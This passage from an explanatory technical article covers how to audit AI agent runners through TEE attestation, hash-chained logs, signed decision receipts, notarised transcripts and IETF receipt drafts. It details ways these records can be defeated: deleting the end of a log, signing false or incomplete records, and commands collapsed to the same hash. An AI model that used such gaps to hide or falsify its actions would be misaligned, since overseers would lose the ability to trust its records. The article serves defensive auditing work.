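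Software can also change after it has loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug in Rex while it is running, the measurement taken at loading stays the same, and a new challenge still gets a valid answer. An owner who fixes such a bug also has to remove the old version's measurement from the approved list, or an attacker could load that version again.

Every attestation requires trusting whoever makes and signs for the hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail* and AEGIS both ran on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE from AWS, so their users have to trust AWS to measure the software correctly and protect the signing keys. This helps protect users from a dishonest developer who rents a machine from AWS, but not from AWS itself.

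Attestation is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers defeated the memory protection of current Intel and AMD server processors using inexpensive equipment attached to the machine. Some of these attacks extracted attestation signing keys, which would let an attacker produce valid attestations for software running outside a TEE. The guarantees in Abdollahi et al. and Xie et al. exclude physical attacks. The risk is small for a runner in the company's own locked data centre, but an attestation from a machine in a stranger's office deserves much less trust.

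### A hash chain with three entries

Attestation can't tell the company what the runner did last night, so it also needs a log that an attacker can't quietly rewrite. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hashₙ = H(contentsₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Suppose Rex makes three decisions. The hashes below are shortened and invented:

```
1  10:01  allow  read app.conf      previous: none   hash: a1f4
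2  10:02  deny   delete debug.log   previous: a1f4   hash: 7c09
3  10:04  allow  upload debug.gz    previous: 7c09   hash: e35b
```

Suppose an attacker wants to alter this log. The company can check the log using only the chain, or it can also compare the log with a copy of the latest hash, e35b, kept on another machine.

| Change | Chain alone | With e35b stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Change "deny" to "allow" in entry 2 | Detected, because the contents no longer give 7c09 | Detected |
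| Change entry 2 and its hash | Detected, because entry 3 still contains 7c09 | Detected |
| Delete entry 2 | Detected, because entry 3 refers to a missing entry | Detected |
| Delete entry 3 | Not detected | Detected, because e35b is missing |
| Change entry 2 and recompute every later hash | Not detected | Detected, because the last hash is no longer e35b |
| Never record an action | Not detected | Not detected |

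Signing each entry would stop an outsider from recomputing the chain, but an attacker who controls the runner usually has its signing key too. The stored hash has to be somewhere the runner can't change it. As the log grows, the company can check that the third entry still has the hash e35b.

Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested whether deletions from the end of a log can be detected, using a system that records authorization decisions for Claude Code and Codex. The log had 600 entries, and an auditor had a separate checkpoint covering the first 400. When Zhou deleted the last 250 entries, the log still passed its own check, but the auditor detected the loss. When Zhou deleted only the last 50, neither check detected it. An attacker could therefore erase up to the last 200 entries without detection.

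A checkpoint takes up less than 200 bytes, so even frequent checkpoints need little storage. But CATP only prepares checkpoints, and the owner has to set up a program that sends them elsewhere. If that program fails, the unprotected part of the log keeps growing.

### Permission recorded and action completed

CATP saves its decision to disk before it lets a tool call run, and refuses the call if it can't save the record. So an approved action can't start without a record, but the record can't show that the action finished, or even that it began. The power failure before the log upload showed the same limit in ZeroGate's receipts.

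A missing completion record doesn't prove that nothing happened. In Zhou's tests, Codex made an approved file edit but never sent the completion event that should have followed, so an auditor who counted only those events would have missed the change.

The best evidence that an action took effect comes from the system it affected. For the log upload, the archive could sign a receipt with the file's digest and the time it stored the file. The company could then match this receipt with the runner's, which proves that the upload was permitted.

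Many services don't sign their replies, so *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses notarised transcripts. An independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection to the service, so the agent's host can later prove what the service replied but can't invent a reply. The service doesn't have to change anything. The overhead was usually under three times that of a direct call, which would be acceptable for a payment but burdensome for every file an agent reads.

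The host can still withhold an unfavorable transcript, or ask the same question five times and show only the most favorable answer. A transcript also proves only what the service replied, so if the archive wrongly confirms an upload, the transcript will contain the same error.

### Valid signatures on false records

A valid signature doesn't show that a record is true. An attacker who takes over Rex can delete the billing log, then produce a validly signed record saying that Rex refused the deletion.

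Signatures help even less with omissions. Suppose a compromised runner deletes three files and signs records for only two. Both records pass every check, and neither shows that a third file was deleted. Numbering the records doesn't solve this, because the runner can leave the third deletion unnumbered. Only an independent source, such as an operating-system log that the runner can't edit, could reveal it.

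Attestation ties the signing key to particular software. Airlock's log starts with the Airlock VM's attestation, which identifies the key and the VM's current boot. An auditor can therefore tell which software wrote the records, as well as which key signed them. If that software records events correctly and nobody has taken it over, the records are true. An attacker who takes it over later can add false records but can't change those already in the outside ledger.

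Even an honest signer doesn't guarantee a consistent record, as Zhou found by deliberately signing contradictory receipts. A CATP receipt copies details such as the decision and the tool's name from the log entry it refers to. The auditor gets the receipt and a copy of the log up to that entry. CATP's original checking program gave the right result in eight of the 13 cases Zhou prepared.

In each of the other five cases, the program accepted a receipt in which one detail (the decision, tool, reason, applicable rule or time) didn't match the log entry the receipt named. The program had confirmed that the signature was valid and the log was intact, but it hadn't compared these details. After Zhou added the comparisons, all 13 cases gave the right result.

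Another fault arises before CATP signs anything. Zhou gave CATP's adapter for Codex, the part that translates requests into a standard form, these two commands:

```
printf  "%s"  "a b"      prints: a b
printf  "%s"  "a"  "b"   prints: ab
```

The adapter joined the parts of each command with spaces, which erased the difference between the two commands. Both got the same description and hash, so no later check could distinguish them. As with canonical actions, a hash protects only the details that the translation keeps. Zhou used artificial inputs and didn't show that the current Codex sends commands in this form.

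CATP's checks and records added a median of 85 milliseconds to each tool call. CATP could handle about 255 calls a minute, which is just enough for an agent that makes 200. Checking a receipt took 174 milliseconds, but that delay hardly matters because auditors can check receipts long after the action.

### Drafts and standards for receipts

A common format would let an auditor check receipts from different companies' runners with the same program. Several people have proposed one as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it, and publication doesn't mean the IETF has approved it.

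*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a short receipt with the tool's name, the decision, the time and, optionally, a hash of the policy. It is an individual draft from April 2026 that expires on 27 October 2026. The receipts leave out the tool's arguments to protect private data, so an auditor could learn that Rex allowed a deletion but not which file was deleted, unless the receipt includes an optional hash of the full request.

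*A Runtime Verification Receipt Format for Agent Auditing* (Wang and Wang, 2026) defines a receipt with one hash of the arguments that the verifier approved and another of those that the tool received. If the two differ, the arguments changed between approval and execution. This is also an individual draft, published in August 2026 and due to expire on 8 February 2027. It describes the signature as covering all 29 fields of a receipt, but its basic formula covers only nine and omits the nonce and the expiry time. With the basic formula, someone could change either without invalidating the signature. A longer formula in the draft includes both.

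Zhou discusses another draft, the Permit profile, which ties a decision to the exact request before the action runs. This is also an individual proposal that the IETF hasn't adopted.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general way to register signed statements in a public record. The IETF published it as RFC 9943 on its Standards Track. A company could use this architecture to store a runner's receipts outside the runner's control. But RFC 9943 doesn't define what an agent's receipt should contain, and registering a false receipt proves only that someone submitted it.
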